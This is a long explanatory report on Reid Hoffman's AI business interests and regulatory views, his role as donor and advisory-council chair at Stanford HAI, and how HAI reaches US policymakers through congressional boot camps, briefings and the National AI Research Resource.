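# Reid Hoffman, Stanford HAI and AI policy in Washington

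## Hoffman's companies, advisory posts and views on AI regulation

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded the professional networking site LinkedIn in 2003 and has since backed several of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. He is also a prominent donor to the Democratic Party. He chairs the advisory council of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) and funds its largest research grants. The institute opened in March 2019 and works on research, education and policy across the university. Its staff teach congressional aides about AI and work with federal agencies, so Hoffman's role there is one of several ways he might influence US government policy on AI.

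A person can have such a route without changing any decision, so it helps to distinguish access from influence. Access is a documented chance to put a view to a decision-maker, such as a meeting, a board seat or an invitation. Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the person. In a January 2025 talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* (2025), Hoffman said he had been telling European leaders that AI is a football match between the Americans and the Chinese in which the European Union wants to be the referee, and that the referee never wins. He said the line "got repeated back to me", so he thought it was going around. If his account is right, he had access and his metaphor spread. Showing influence would require a European rule that came out differently because of what he said, and he named none.

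### Companies and investments

Hoffman was an early investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and sat on its board until March 2023. According to GeekWire (2026), he resigned over potential conflicts with the AI portfolio of Greylock, the venture capital firm where he has been a partner since 2009, and with Inflection AI, a start-up he co-founded in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Inflection made a chatbot called Pi.

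In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, put him in charge of a new Microsoft AI division and signed a licensing deal with Inflection reportedly worth $650 million. Hoffman was on both sides of the deal because he had been a Microsoft director since 2017, after the company bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion. He served on the Microsoft board's committee for environmental, social and public policy matters.

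On June 2, 2026, Hoffman told Microsoft that he would not stand for re-election to its board at the 2026 annual meeting. He remains a director until then. Microsoft reported no disagreement with him. A conservative shareholder group had urged investors to vote him out three years running, partly over his political activities, but shareholders re-elected him each time, as GeekWire notes. In Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026), he said he was leaving because he needed "to get back to founder mode" at Manas AI, a company that uses AI to look for cancer drugs. He and the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee had announced the company in January 2025.

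His stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, is less clear. In October 2025 he said that Greylock had invested in the company, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). The following June, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called Hoffman himself an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, as did *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, on the website of Masters of Scale, a podcast he hosts. That could mean a personal stake in Anthropic or only his share of Greylock's.

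Hoffman's newest role is at Mosaic Ventures, a London firm that now describes European AI as its sole focus. He said in September 2026 that he was joining as an advisory partner. According to Dina (2026), in *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner*, he has been an investor in Mosaic from the start, and Mosaic in turn holds a stake in Manas.

The breadth of this list matters for US policy because a federal rule on the largest AI developers would affect Hoffman's finances almost regardless of which developer it hit hardest. He is open about these interests. When the presider at the Council on Foreign Relations introduced him as a Microsoft director and early OpenAI investor, Hoffman added that he was also a co-founder of AI companies.

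### Seats in government and at think tanks

Hoffman has served twice on the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on technology. Defense Secretary Ash Carter launched it in March 2016 under Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. Carter added Hoffman that June, along with a retired admiral and the writer Walter Isaacson (Edwards, 2016, *Ashton Carter Announces New Members of Defense Innovation Board*). Hoffman was one of seven new members appointed in October 2022, when former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg was chair. GovCon Wire's *DOD Appoints 7 New Members to Defense Innovation Board* (2022) listed Inflection AI among his affiliations. He spoke at the board's October 17 meeting, according to an official photograph's caption (Ferdinando, 2022, *Defense Innovation Board Meets at the Pentagon*).

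Between those two appointments, the board wrote a set of ethical principles for military AI. According to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, the work took 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings and ended in a vote on October 31, 2019. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list twelve voting members, including those who dialled in, and record that they approved the principles unanimously after a debate about what the minute-taker called the "off switch question". Hoffman is not listed among the voting members or the speakers.

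This settles whether Hoffman voted, but not whether he was still a member. The lists of voting members seem to be incomplete. In the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020), from September of that year, Kurt DelBene of Microsoft takes part in the discussion but is not among the thirteen members listed at the top. Hoffman is not listed there either. The board thanked its outgoing members at that meeting without naming them, so he may have left before, during or after the drafting. Even if he had voted, it would have been on advice, since the Department of Defense describes the board as an independent advisory committee that conducts studies and presents the results.

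His think-tank ties are looser. The Council on Foreign Relations, an influential foreign-policy organisation, lists him only as a member. Columbia SIPA's *Reid Hoffman*, a biography from the university's school of international and public affairs, lists him on the boards of New America, a Washington think tank, the Berggruen Institute and Stanford HAI. The biography is undated, but it includes his book *Impromptu* and not *Superagency*, published in January 2025, so it probably predates that month and cannot show that he is still on New America's board. It lists no role for him at the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank on AI and national security that Schmidt founded after his time at the Defense Innovation Board.

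### What he wants from regulation

*Superagency*, which Hoffman wrote with Greg Beato, argues that AI will expand what people can do. In the January 2025 talk he placed himself among the "bloomers", who want to speed AI up while being careful about risks. He contrasted them with "doomers", who would stop AI, "gloomers", who think it inevitable and bad, and "zoomers", who would build everything as fast as possible.

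Hoffman would start regulation with the worst cases, having government guard directly against rogue states, terrorists, and criminals who might take down the power grid. For most other harms he prefers measurement to detailed rules. The regulator would name the harm, decide how to measure it, require auditors to check, and impose a penalty that grows with the damage. For terrorist videos on social media, for example, he would fine platforms a little for a video that hardly anyone saw, more once 10,000 people had seen it, and more again at 100,000. Companies would work out how to avoid the fines, rather than being ordered to hold every post for fifteen minutes. AI developers would also have safety plans and auditors, and government could inspect the audits even if the public could not.

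The example works well because views are easy to count and one view does little harm. It fits the dangers Hoffman ranks first less well, because a single case of one of those may be a disaster. For those dangers, he relies more on testing and on caution about open weights, the release of a trained model's internal numbers so that anyone can run and alter it. He called himself a "massive open source advocate" for ordinary software, but said that someone could easily rework an open model to give advice on making anthrax.

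He also praised President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump had just rescinded, as "very well developed and handled". He liked that officials had brought in the leading laboratories and pressed them on risks, security plans and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He thinks people from industry have to help write the rules because "nobody else actually really understands it". Although he chairs an academic institute's advisory council, he said academics generally don't understand the scale of the technology. That view bears on how much he would expect professors to contribute to policy on their own.

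The obvious objection is that this gives the regulated companies, several of them Hoffman's, a large say in their own regulation. Hoffman told the audience that people had often dismissed his talk of a race with China as an industrialist's plea to be left alone. He said he was speaking for society as well as industry, and that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap model had shaken markets that week, had proved him right. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu, said that innovation tends to concentrate wealth and power unless political institutions prevent it, and asked which institutions Hoffman would build. Hoffman pointed to auditors and public-private partnerships, and added that Apple's chief executive uses the same iPhone as an Uber driver. That is a fair point about access to the product, but it doesn't address who gets the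 profits or the power.

In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI*, Hoffman accepted a firmer measure, legal liability for developers where they are much better placed than users to provide safety.

### The dispute over Anthropic

By October 2025 the argument had become partisan. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law requiring more transparency from large AI developers, and had opposed a federal bill that would have blocked state AI rules for a decade. Hoffman replied on X that Anthropic was "one of the good guys". He wrote that Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI safely, while some other labs clearly disregarded safety. Sacks called him "the leading funder of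 lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Hoffman offered to talk once Sacks was ready for "a professional conversation".

Hoffman was a director of one of the four companies he praised and had invested in another. His firm, Greylock, had invested in a third, Anthropic, and he disclosed that stake. In the remarks Nolan quotes, Hoffman defends the companies' conduct but takes no position on SB 53 or the federal bill, so the remarks are weak evidence of what he wanted Congress to do.

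The exchange also fits with other signs that Hoffman had little access to the Trump White House. He supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and was not invited to the inauguration, as he explained in The Public's Radio's *The tech bro who wasn't on Trump's inauguration stage*. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, he described himself as building businesses rather than making overtures to Trump. In November 2025, after Trump called for a probe, the Justice Department said it would investigate Jeffrey Epstein's ties to Hoffman and other Democrats. Hoffman has called the scrutiny baseless and politically motivated.

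Hoffman continued to criticise the administration from outside. In June 2026 the government used an export-control order to make Anthropic pull its Fable and Mythos models. He acknowledged that there might be a legitimate cybersecurity reason but called the approach "autocratic willy-nilly", because officials had not explained any principle that would apply equally to other companies.

### The "dual mandate"

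On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most powerful models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Four days later, Hoffman (2026) published the essay *AI for All Americans*, in which he conceded more to people worried about AI than he had in his 2025 talk. He wrote that there is "genuine existential risk", meaning a risk to humanity's survival. He applauded Amodei's plan, which would also place independent evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinate government safety requirements.

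He objected that an agreement on pace would leave open how ordinary Americans benefit. He therefore proposed a "dual mandate" of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI, pursued while keeping the public safe. He rejected a moratorium because he thinks it depends on an unrealistic degree of global cooperation and would leave the technology to less accountable actors, including China. He also rejected unchecked speed because its advocates offer nothing definite to a worker who loses a job in 2027 or to a family that can't afford the basics now.

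Hoffman used data centres as his test case. He wants local governments to bargain in public, using all their leverage, and the communities that will live beside a data centre to decide whether it gets built. If a company asks for a thirty-year tax break and leaves residents to pay for new power lines, he considers that "a deal people are right to reject". He had changed his mind about data centres' effect on electricity prices, or at least his emphasis. In April he said that rising electricity costs had "no correlation with the data centers", according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026). In September he wrote that data centres had pushed prices up by 20% in places like New Jersey, and he criticised accelerationists for denying the connection.

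He specified the terms in a Washington Post interview the same week, which the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ summarised in *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026). Companies would owe residents legally binding benefits such as lower electricity bills, guaranteed jobs, and protection of water and air. He also suggested free AI assistants to help Americans with health, education and legal questions. These proposals are more concrete than anything in the 2025 talk. They would require public money or pressure on companies, but the summary has no estimate of the cost.

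Hoffman was more guarded about slowing down in the interview than in the essay. He accepted that AI could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but said it could also strengthen cyber defence and speed up vaccines. By December he clearly opposed slowing down. "It’s not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities," he told a conference in San Francisco (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*). He expected a "cyber hurricane" in 2027 and wanted more computing power to go into defence. When he applauded Amodei in September, he was probably supporting the evaluators and the safety requirements much more than the slower pace.

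## What Hoffman does at Stanford HAI and what he pays for

Stanford launched HAI at a symposium on March 18, 2019. Hoffman, who already chaired its advisory council, was among the speakers. The institute's co-directors were philosophy professor John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost, and computer science professor Fei-Fei Li, who had led the university's AI laboratory. Adams reports in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that about 200 faculty members from all seven of Stanford's schools were taking part and that HAI had already supported some 55 research teams.

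Almost all seventeen members of the first council came from technology companies and investment firms. Jeff Dean was at Google and Eric Schmidt at its parent company, Alphabet. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, a researcher, were at Microsoft. James Manyika was at the consultancy McKinsey. Eight members worked at investment firms, including Hoffman and Jerry Yang, who co-founded Yahoo. Adams listed only one member under a university, the former Stanford president John Hennessy, who had become chairman of Alphabet the year before.

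HAI soon broadened the council, which had at least 25 members by 2019–20, according to HAI's annual report for that year. They included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, union leader Mary Kay Henry, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court. Chairing the council gave Hoffman a reason to be in touch with people who knew government well, but it is hard to say how much this added to the contacts he already had. He had already served under Schmidt on the Defense Innovation Board and was a director of Microsoft, Scott's employer.

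In *The Utopian Vision of AI*, an essay for the day of HAI's launch, Hoffman offered a question that he would keep asking as the technology developed: "What could possibly go right?" He used it again six years later in the subtitle of *Superagency*. He accepted that it was also crucial to ask what could go wrong, and expected HAI to keep doing so. He also addressed the worry that companies would steer AI towards whatever made money. Inventors and businesses seeking profit had produced the steam engine and the assembly line, he wrote, while governments had provided stability and infrastructure and had later curbed capitalism's excesses with child labour and consumer protection laws. He was making a similar argument in 2025. His faith in companies therefore predates Inflection, though he was already on Microsoft's board when he wrote the essay.

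### What the council does and who chairs it

The council's job is to give HAI expert advice on its mission and programmes. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), Hennessy said that it also helps to "identify and secure the resources" that the institute needs, which means that members help to raise money. Hoffman was an unusually generous member, but several others have also given their own money. Steve Denning, a vice chair of the council, and his wife Roberta supported HAI's early seed grants, and the institute's directors have the Denning name in their titles. HAI has fellowships named after Ram Shriram and his wife, and one of its senior fellows holds a professorship named after Yang and his wife.

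Hoffman no longer chairs the council. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) and *Annual Report 2024* (2024) list him as chair, and the latter covers the year to August 2024. The following year's report thanks the council but doesn't name a chair or any members. On May 4, 2026, Stanford merged HAI with its data science initiative and announced that Hennessy and Li would co-chair the council, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). The interview HAI published that day does not mention Hoffman.

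Hoffman may still be an ordinary member of the Advisory Council, since Stanford HAI's profile of him still appeared under that heading on May 25, 2026. This is weak evidence, because nobody seems to have updated the profile for years. It calls *Blitzscaling*, which came out in 2018, his new book. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, an HAI centre that studies AI and work, also lists him in its Advisory Group.

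If the chairmanship gave him influence, it did so from March 2019 until some point between late 2024 and May 2026, a period that covers the whole Biden administration. His successors also have ties to the industry, Hennessy through Alphabet and Li as the founder of the AI start-up World Labs.

The council does not manage the institute. James Landay, a computer scientist who had been a co-director, became sole director in the merger. According to Stanford HAI's *People of HAI*, he leads the institute with Russell Wald, the executive director, who previously built up its policy programme.

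### How the Hoffman-Yee grants work

Hoffman and his wife, Michelle Yee, fund HAI's largest research grants, which the institute launched in 2020 and has since awarded every two years. Applicants in the latest round started with a two-page letter of intent, due in January 2026. They had to explain in non-technical language what they wanted to do, how people tackle the problem today, what the risks were, and who would care if they succeeded. A review committee then chose which teams could submit full proposals in April.

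Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant, Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* set out the criteria for both stages. The committee would look for lasting collaboration between disciplines, ideas bolder than those existing funders usually support, and projects that would train future leaders in AI. Only Stanford faculty could lead a project. HAI also said it was particularly interested that year in scientific discovery, education and robotics.

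A winning team gets up to $500,000 for its first year and presents its work to HAI's directors after six months. At the end of the year, the teams compete for up to $2 million more each over two years. Each team submits a progress report, speaks at a public symposium and interviews privately with the selection committee. The most recent contest took two days in October 2025. HAI announced in *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025* (2025) that five of the six teams from the 2024 round had won further funding.

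Before HAI releases any money, proposals also go through an Ethics and Society Review, which looks for ways the research might harm society. Stanford HAI cites an evaluation in which 58% of the researchers felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

Professors choose the winners, as far as HAI has described the process. In 2022, more than 20 proposals went through two rounds of faculty review, according to Stanford HAI (2022), and Etchemendy chaired the selection committee that academic year. HAI has not described any role for Hoffman in the selection. It tells winners to acknowledge the institute in their publications, but the required wording doesn't mention Hoffman or Yee, so a congressional aide who reads one of the resulting papers could easily miss where the money came from.

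### How much money is involved

HAI's announcements do not give the size of the couple's gift, which Stanford HAI (2024) called "generous". HAI put the total awarded in grants at $27.6 million in December 2025, and seven new teams won a combined $3.5 million in November 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*, bringing the total to $31.1 million. Hoffman and Yee have probably committed at least that much, unless Stanford invested their gift and has been paying for some of the grants out of the returns.

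HAI has published conflicting figures for the 2022 round. It wrote in its annual report for that year that six teams were "each awarded" $2.75 million, but its original announcement gave $2.75 million as the total for all six. The announcement is right, because six awards of that size would come to $16.5 million, more than the total of all the research grants HAI issued that year. Stanford HAI's *Four Research Teams Awarded New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding* (2023) also put the programme's running total at only $17.75 million, after two rounds and further awards. The average in 2022 was therefore about $458,000 a team, which fits a ceiling of $500,000 if some teams asked for less.

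In the 2022 fiscal year the Hoffman-Yee grants came to $6.0 million of the $11.1 million that HAI issued in research support, or 54%. Another $3.2 million consisted of credits for computing time on commercial cloud services. Without those credits, the Hoffman-Yee share rises to 75%. HAI's later reports allow the same calculation for two more years:

| Fiscal year | Hoffman-Yee grants | All research grants | Hoffman-Yee share | Share without cloud credits | HAI's total income |
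|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.0m | $11.1m | 54% | 75% | $64.9m |
| 2024 | $6.1m | $10.4m | 59% | 71% | $39.1m |
| 2025 | $3.0m | $5.7m | 53% | 57% | $36.2m |

The grants matter much more to HAI's research programme than to the institute as a whole. They equalled 9% of HAI's total income in 2022, 16% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, but these percentages only compare sizes, since HAI may have received the couple's money in other years. Most of the rest of HAI's income also comes from private sources. Gifts and other income made up more than four-fifths of the total in each of the three years, and sponsored research never exceeded 7%.

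If Hoffman stopped giving, HAI would keep its staff and policy work but would have to find new funding for about half of its grants. This gives him some leverage, even if he never uses it.

### Whether donors tilt the research

Critics of corporate money in universities argue that funders can shape research without dictating results. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made this case in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), comparing how large technology companies fund academics with the tobacco industry's methods. They argued that such funding improves a company's image, influences the decisions of universities that accept it, affects which questions scientists choose to study, and helps companies find academics who are already sympathetic. They wrote about companies, not individual donors, but an investor with stakes in several AI developers has many of the same interests.

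At HAI the argument applies most directly to the corporate members. HAI offers them projects with faculty members that are "aligned with their biggest R&D challenges", so the companies' needs help set the topic from the start. HAI says it secured $22 million through its industry programmes in the 2024–25 academic year. It issued $3 million in Hoffman-Yee grants that year. Hoffman's gift has less direct influence on the choice of subject, because HAI writes the call for proposals and professors pick the winners.

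The foundation-models project, one of the six winners in 2022, allows a partial test. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as Inflection's Pi. The team's leader, Percy Liang, directs HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models. His team set out to improve the models while studying problems such as privacy and intellectual property.

In October 2023 Liang and his colleagues published the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scored ten leading developers on 100 yes-or-no criteria covering how they built their models, what the models could do, and how people used them. Inflection met 21 of the criteria and came ninth, ahead of Amazon with 12. Meta came first with 54, and OpenAI, which Hoffman had backed early, scored 48.

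Hoffman's money evidently did not get Inflection a good score. The following month, HAI announced that Liang's team was one of four that would get up to $2 million more. This does not prove that Hoffman tolerated the criticism. The teams had presented their work at a symposium in September, so the committee may have decided before the index came out, and there is no sign that Hoffman took part in the decision. It is also uncertain whether the grant paid for the index, although Stanford HAI did count research on transparency among the team's work. Favouring a donor would also be difficult in an index with published criteria, since anyone can check the scores.

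The same project also raises a conflict of interest within HAI's leadership. Liang's thirteen co-investigators included Li, then co-director of HAI, and several of its associate directors; Li's fellow co-director chaired the selection committee. Recusals could have dealt with this, but anyone worried about favouritism in the 2022 awards has more reason to ask about HAI's leaders than about Hoffman.

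We also can't learn much from a low score for Inflection about the choice of topics, where Abdalla and Abdalla's argument is hardest to test. One of the other 2022 winners worked on social media algorithms that serve society better than those built to maximise engagement, an unflattering subject for Hoffman, who made his fortune from a social network. But none of the six projects was mainly about market concentration or how governments should regulate AI companies, subjects on which Hoffman has a good deal to lose. Perhaps HAI received no strong proposals on them, or perhaps professors guessed that a project with more engineering stood a better chance. Reading the rejected proposals would help settle this, but it would not show which ideas nobody submitted.

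More recent awards overlap with Hoffman's business interests in a different way. Three of the five teams that won further money in 2025 were building AI models of cells, genomes or the brain. The cell team hopes its work will lead to better drugs, which Hoffman's company Manas AI is also trying to develop. Favouritism is unlikely, since HAI chose these teams in 2024, before he announced Manas. The cell team has also released its biomedical research assistant, Biomni, as open-source software that Manas's competitors can use.

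HAI and its grant winners have been more open than Hoffman's caution about open weights would suggest. Landay told Stanford HAI in 2026 that the institute's work has to include open data and open models. One of the projects that Hoffman and Yee paid for is Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA, and the team has published its parameters, training code and data. Hoffman might well see no danger in releasing a genome model, as opposed to a chatbot. But Brian Hie, one of Evo 2's scientists, told Stanford HAI that the grant had "kickstarted" the project "in large part", and a donor who imposed his views on open weights would probably have attached conditions to the model's release.

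## How Stanford HAI reaches policymakers in Washington

HAI has a policy team that works directly with the federal government, and this work is separate from the research that Hoffman funds. According to HAI, the team dealt with more than 30 federal agencies, congressional offices and foreign delegations in the 2021–22 academic year. Russell Wald ran the team at the time.

### The Congressional Boot Camp

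Every August since 2022, HAI has flown a group of congressional aides to Stanford for a three-day course on AI. It also pays for their hotel, meals and transport in the Bay Area. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026) invites mid-level and senior permanent staff to apply.

Stanford's boot camps for Congress began before HAI existed and five years before Hoffman became chair of its advisory council. Wald and two Stanford colleagues, Amy Zegart and Herb Lin, founded the first one, on cybersecurity, in 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Wald told VentureBeat, which had a syndication deal with HAI, that a House Ways and Means Committee aide who attended an AI session in 2019 had since joined Biden's cabinet as US trade representative.

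The two parties send similar numbers. Congressional staff must disclose trips that outsiders pay for, and LegiStorm (2024), which tracks people who work in Congress, used those disclosures to count who went:

| Year | Staff attending | From Republican offices | From Democratic offices | Travel cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 11 | 13 | $2,140 |
| 2023 | 32 | 16 | 15 | $1,851 |
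| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 | $1,618 |

The 2022 cost is an average from LegiStorm's *group trip to Stanford, CA sponsored by Stanford University*, while the other two are amounts HAI reported to the House for individual travellers. HAI's own attendance figures differ slightly, at 26 for 2022 and 28 for 2023. In 2025, HAI spent about $1,702 on one House aide, according to a form filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2025).

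Many of these people work for congressional leaders or the relevant committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024) includes a senior policy adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson and the national security adviser to Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries in its final list of participants. Three of the 15 House participants listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for 2025 worked for the Science Committee, which oversees the National Science Foundation.

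The 2023 agenda had 17 sessions. Percy Liang explained foundation models, a psychiatrist spoke about digital addiction, and the aides spent three hours playing the National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. Wald told VentureBeat that HAI wanted to give people the tools to think critically about AI, not "tell them what to do".

HAI does make one request of them, however. Its leaders wrote in *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for this August's course, that lasting American leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". They may well be right, but Stanford would be one of the main beneficiaries of that investment.

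The 2026 course ran from August 10 to 12 and gave more time to chips, energy, robotics and AI agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at the main dinner with Fei-Fei Li and Condoleezza Rice. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, spoke in the closing session. Hoffman was not on the agenda in 2023 or 2026.

### Company speakers and the question of independence

In a Washington Post report, Nitasha Tiku described the 2023 boot camp as "inextricably tied to industry". *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023), a political newsletter, quotes a passage in which she pointed to speakers from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and to Li's past roles at Google Cloud and on Twitter's board. She also named Hoffman as an HAI donor with his own AI start-up.

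Wald replied that his division does not take corporate funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, paid most of the boot camp's costs, according to Best of AI's summary of the coverage. HAI as a whole does take company money, including fees from corporate members. In 2021–22 it gave researchers $2.5 million in credits for Google's cloud and $330,000 in credits for Microsoft's.

Wald's answer addresses the suspicion that companies pay to shape the curriculum, and the 2023 agenda supports him. Only two of its 17 sessions had speakers from technology companies. One was a conversation between Li and James Manyika of Google. The other was a panel on the role of business, with Meta's chief ethicist, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and a venture capitalist who sat on HAI's council. Stanford professors taught most of the rest.

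But companies can benefit from such a trip without organising or paying for it. Under House travel rules, a sponsor that employs registered lobbyists can generally pay only for staff to attend a one-day event, with at most two nights' lodging. Universities are exempt, so HAI could put the aides up for three nights, and Google and Meta, which both employ lobbyists, could speak to them during the trip.

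At the business panel, a House Republican's legislative director asked what AI companies should have to do before the 2024 election. Clark suggested that the FBI could brief companies on manipulation attempts so they would know what to look for, according to *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers*. The suggestion is reasonable, though it would require more of the government than of Anthropic.

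In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2023), Wald listed only HAI as paying for the trip or supporting it in kind. This and the report about the McGovern Foundation could both be true, since HAI may have bought the tickets from its own funds and used the foundation's money for the rest of the course. But someone who read only that entry would not learn of the foundation's role.

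A policy against corporate funding would not exclude a gift from Hoffman either, because he gives as an individual. But his known gift to HAI pays for research grants, and the reports on the 2023 boot camp do not identify him as a funder.

### Briefings, official comments and the AI Index

In 2021–22 Wald's team also took Stanford professors to Washington to brief the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council, the State Department and the CIA. In Congress they met both intelligence committees, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. They also briefed the offices of six senators, including Mark Warner, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, and four representatives, including Anna Eshoo and Jay Obernolte. Warner and Eshoo visited Stanford that year.

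This was impressive access for a three-year-old institute. However, HAI does not record what any of these officials did differently afterwards. Its account of the year's policy work names Wald and various professors but not Hoffman.

The team's written comments are easier to examine because they contain specific advice. When the White House science office asked for public comments that year, HAI responded on biometric technology and on the government's plan for AI research. It also sent recommendations to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards. Agencies often get many such comments, so a sentence in a final policy that matched HAI's advice would not prove that it came from HAI.

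HAI's most widely used policy product is probably the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI research, investment and legislation. HAI held 17 events to promote the 2022 edition and briefed policymakers in Washington. The clearest example of its use that year was in Canada, where a parliamentary committee included Index data in its report on regulating facial recognition.

The evidence from Washington is thinner. At a U.S. House hearing in 2023 or 2024, a speaker cited "a recent study by Stanford University" that ranked universities by the number of AI papers they published. The study was probably the Index. The speaker used it to argue that America's lead was narrowing, which many in Congress already accepted.

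Through the Index, Anthropic also has a closer tie to HAI's policy work than Hoffman formally had through his chairmanship. Clark co-chaired the Index's steering committee in 2023. Michael Sellitto, HAI's deputy director and a co-author of the Index, left in June 2022 to become Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security.

### People who worked on both sides

Several people at HAI have held government posts, or advised the government while at the institute. Daniel Ho, a law professor and HAI associate director, joined the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president. Manyika was its vice chair. At the 2023 boot camp, HAI introduced him to the aides by that title, as a member of its own advisory council, and as a senior vice president of Google, which had a great deal to gain or lose from federal rules.

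Susan Athey, an economist and another associate director, left HAI in July 2022 to become chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The division was already suing Google, which supplies HAI with cloud credits. Her move does not easily fit a simple account in which HAI sends friends of the industry into government.

Others came to HAI from government, including Rohini Kosoglu, who was Vice President Kamala Harris's domestic policy adviser before she became a policy fellow at HAI. In November 2023 she, Ho, Wald and several colleagues published a tracker of the 150 requirements in Biden's executive order on AI. The tracker, listed on Stanford HAI's *Russell Wald* page, helped people see whether agencies were carrying out the order, but it came out after Biden had signed it.

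HAI also has ties to Republicans. Rice served under George W. Bush. Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer in Trump's first administration, spoke at the 2024 boot camp and became director of the White House science office in 2025. At the state level, political scientist Rob Reich agreed to serve on an AI advisory group for California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom (Pinney, 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*).

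These careers give HAI contacts in either party's administration. We can learn little about Hoffman from them, since former cabinet secretaries and well-known Stanford professors can get government posts without a donor's help.

### The National AI Research Resource

The strongest evidence of HAI's influence is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give academic researchers computing power and data at public expense. Universities can't afford enough graphics processors, the chips that train AI, to study the largest models. When Li and Wald made this argument to about 200 congressional staffers in a Senate office building, Stanford had 300 of these chips and Microsoft was expected to have 1.8 million, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*.

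Li and Etchemendy began calling for a national research cloud in 2019. Heinrich, Eshoo and Senator Rob Portman then sponsored legislation for a task force to plan one, and Congress included it in the defence act that became law on January 1, 2021. The task force's twelve members included Li but not Hoffman.

In 2021 HAI published its own blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, by Ho, Wald and two colleagues. It also helped to run two public events on the plan in 2021–22, partly to "combat false narratives" about it, and responded when the task force asked for comments on its interim report. Li was helping to write the federal plan while the institute she co-directed did this work. HAI did all this openly, and a task force on university computing needed people from universities. Even so, HAI had more ways to shape the plan than an ordinary member of the public would.

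The task force finished in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. That June, Li and Reich were among the experts who met President Biden in San Francisco to discuss AI. The group also included prominent critics of technology companies, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. Li talked more about AI's benefits than about its possible threat to humanity, and urged Biden to invest heavily in American research, according to *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers*.

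Four months later, Biden signed an executive order directing the National Science Foundation to start a NAIRR pilot, which opened in January 2024. He might well have ordered the pilot without hearing from Li in person at the June meeting, because the task force had already given the White House a detailed plan. Her earlier work probably mattered more, since HAI had been arguing for the idea before Congress took it up, and one of its directors then helped design it.

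Support in Congress is harder to attribute to HAI. In July 2023 eight members introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have made the NAIRR permanent. HAI had briefed the offices of five of them in 2021–22: Heinrich, Rounds, Cory Booker, Eshoo and Obernolte. But Heinrich and Eshoo had backed the task force before those briefings, so HAI was partly briefing people who already agreed with it. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended.

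Hoffman had no public role in any of these steps. The closest connection is through Microsoft, which pledged $20 million in cloud credits to the pilot while he was on its board. Companies have their own reasons to make such pledges, such as getting researchers used to their products, and a director does not normally decide them. He could have encouraged Li or spoken to officials in private, but universities needed the computers and strongly supported the NAIRR, so HAI's pursuit of it can be explained without a donor's intervention.

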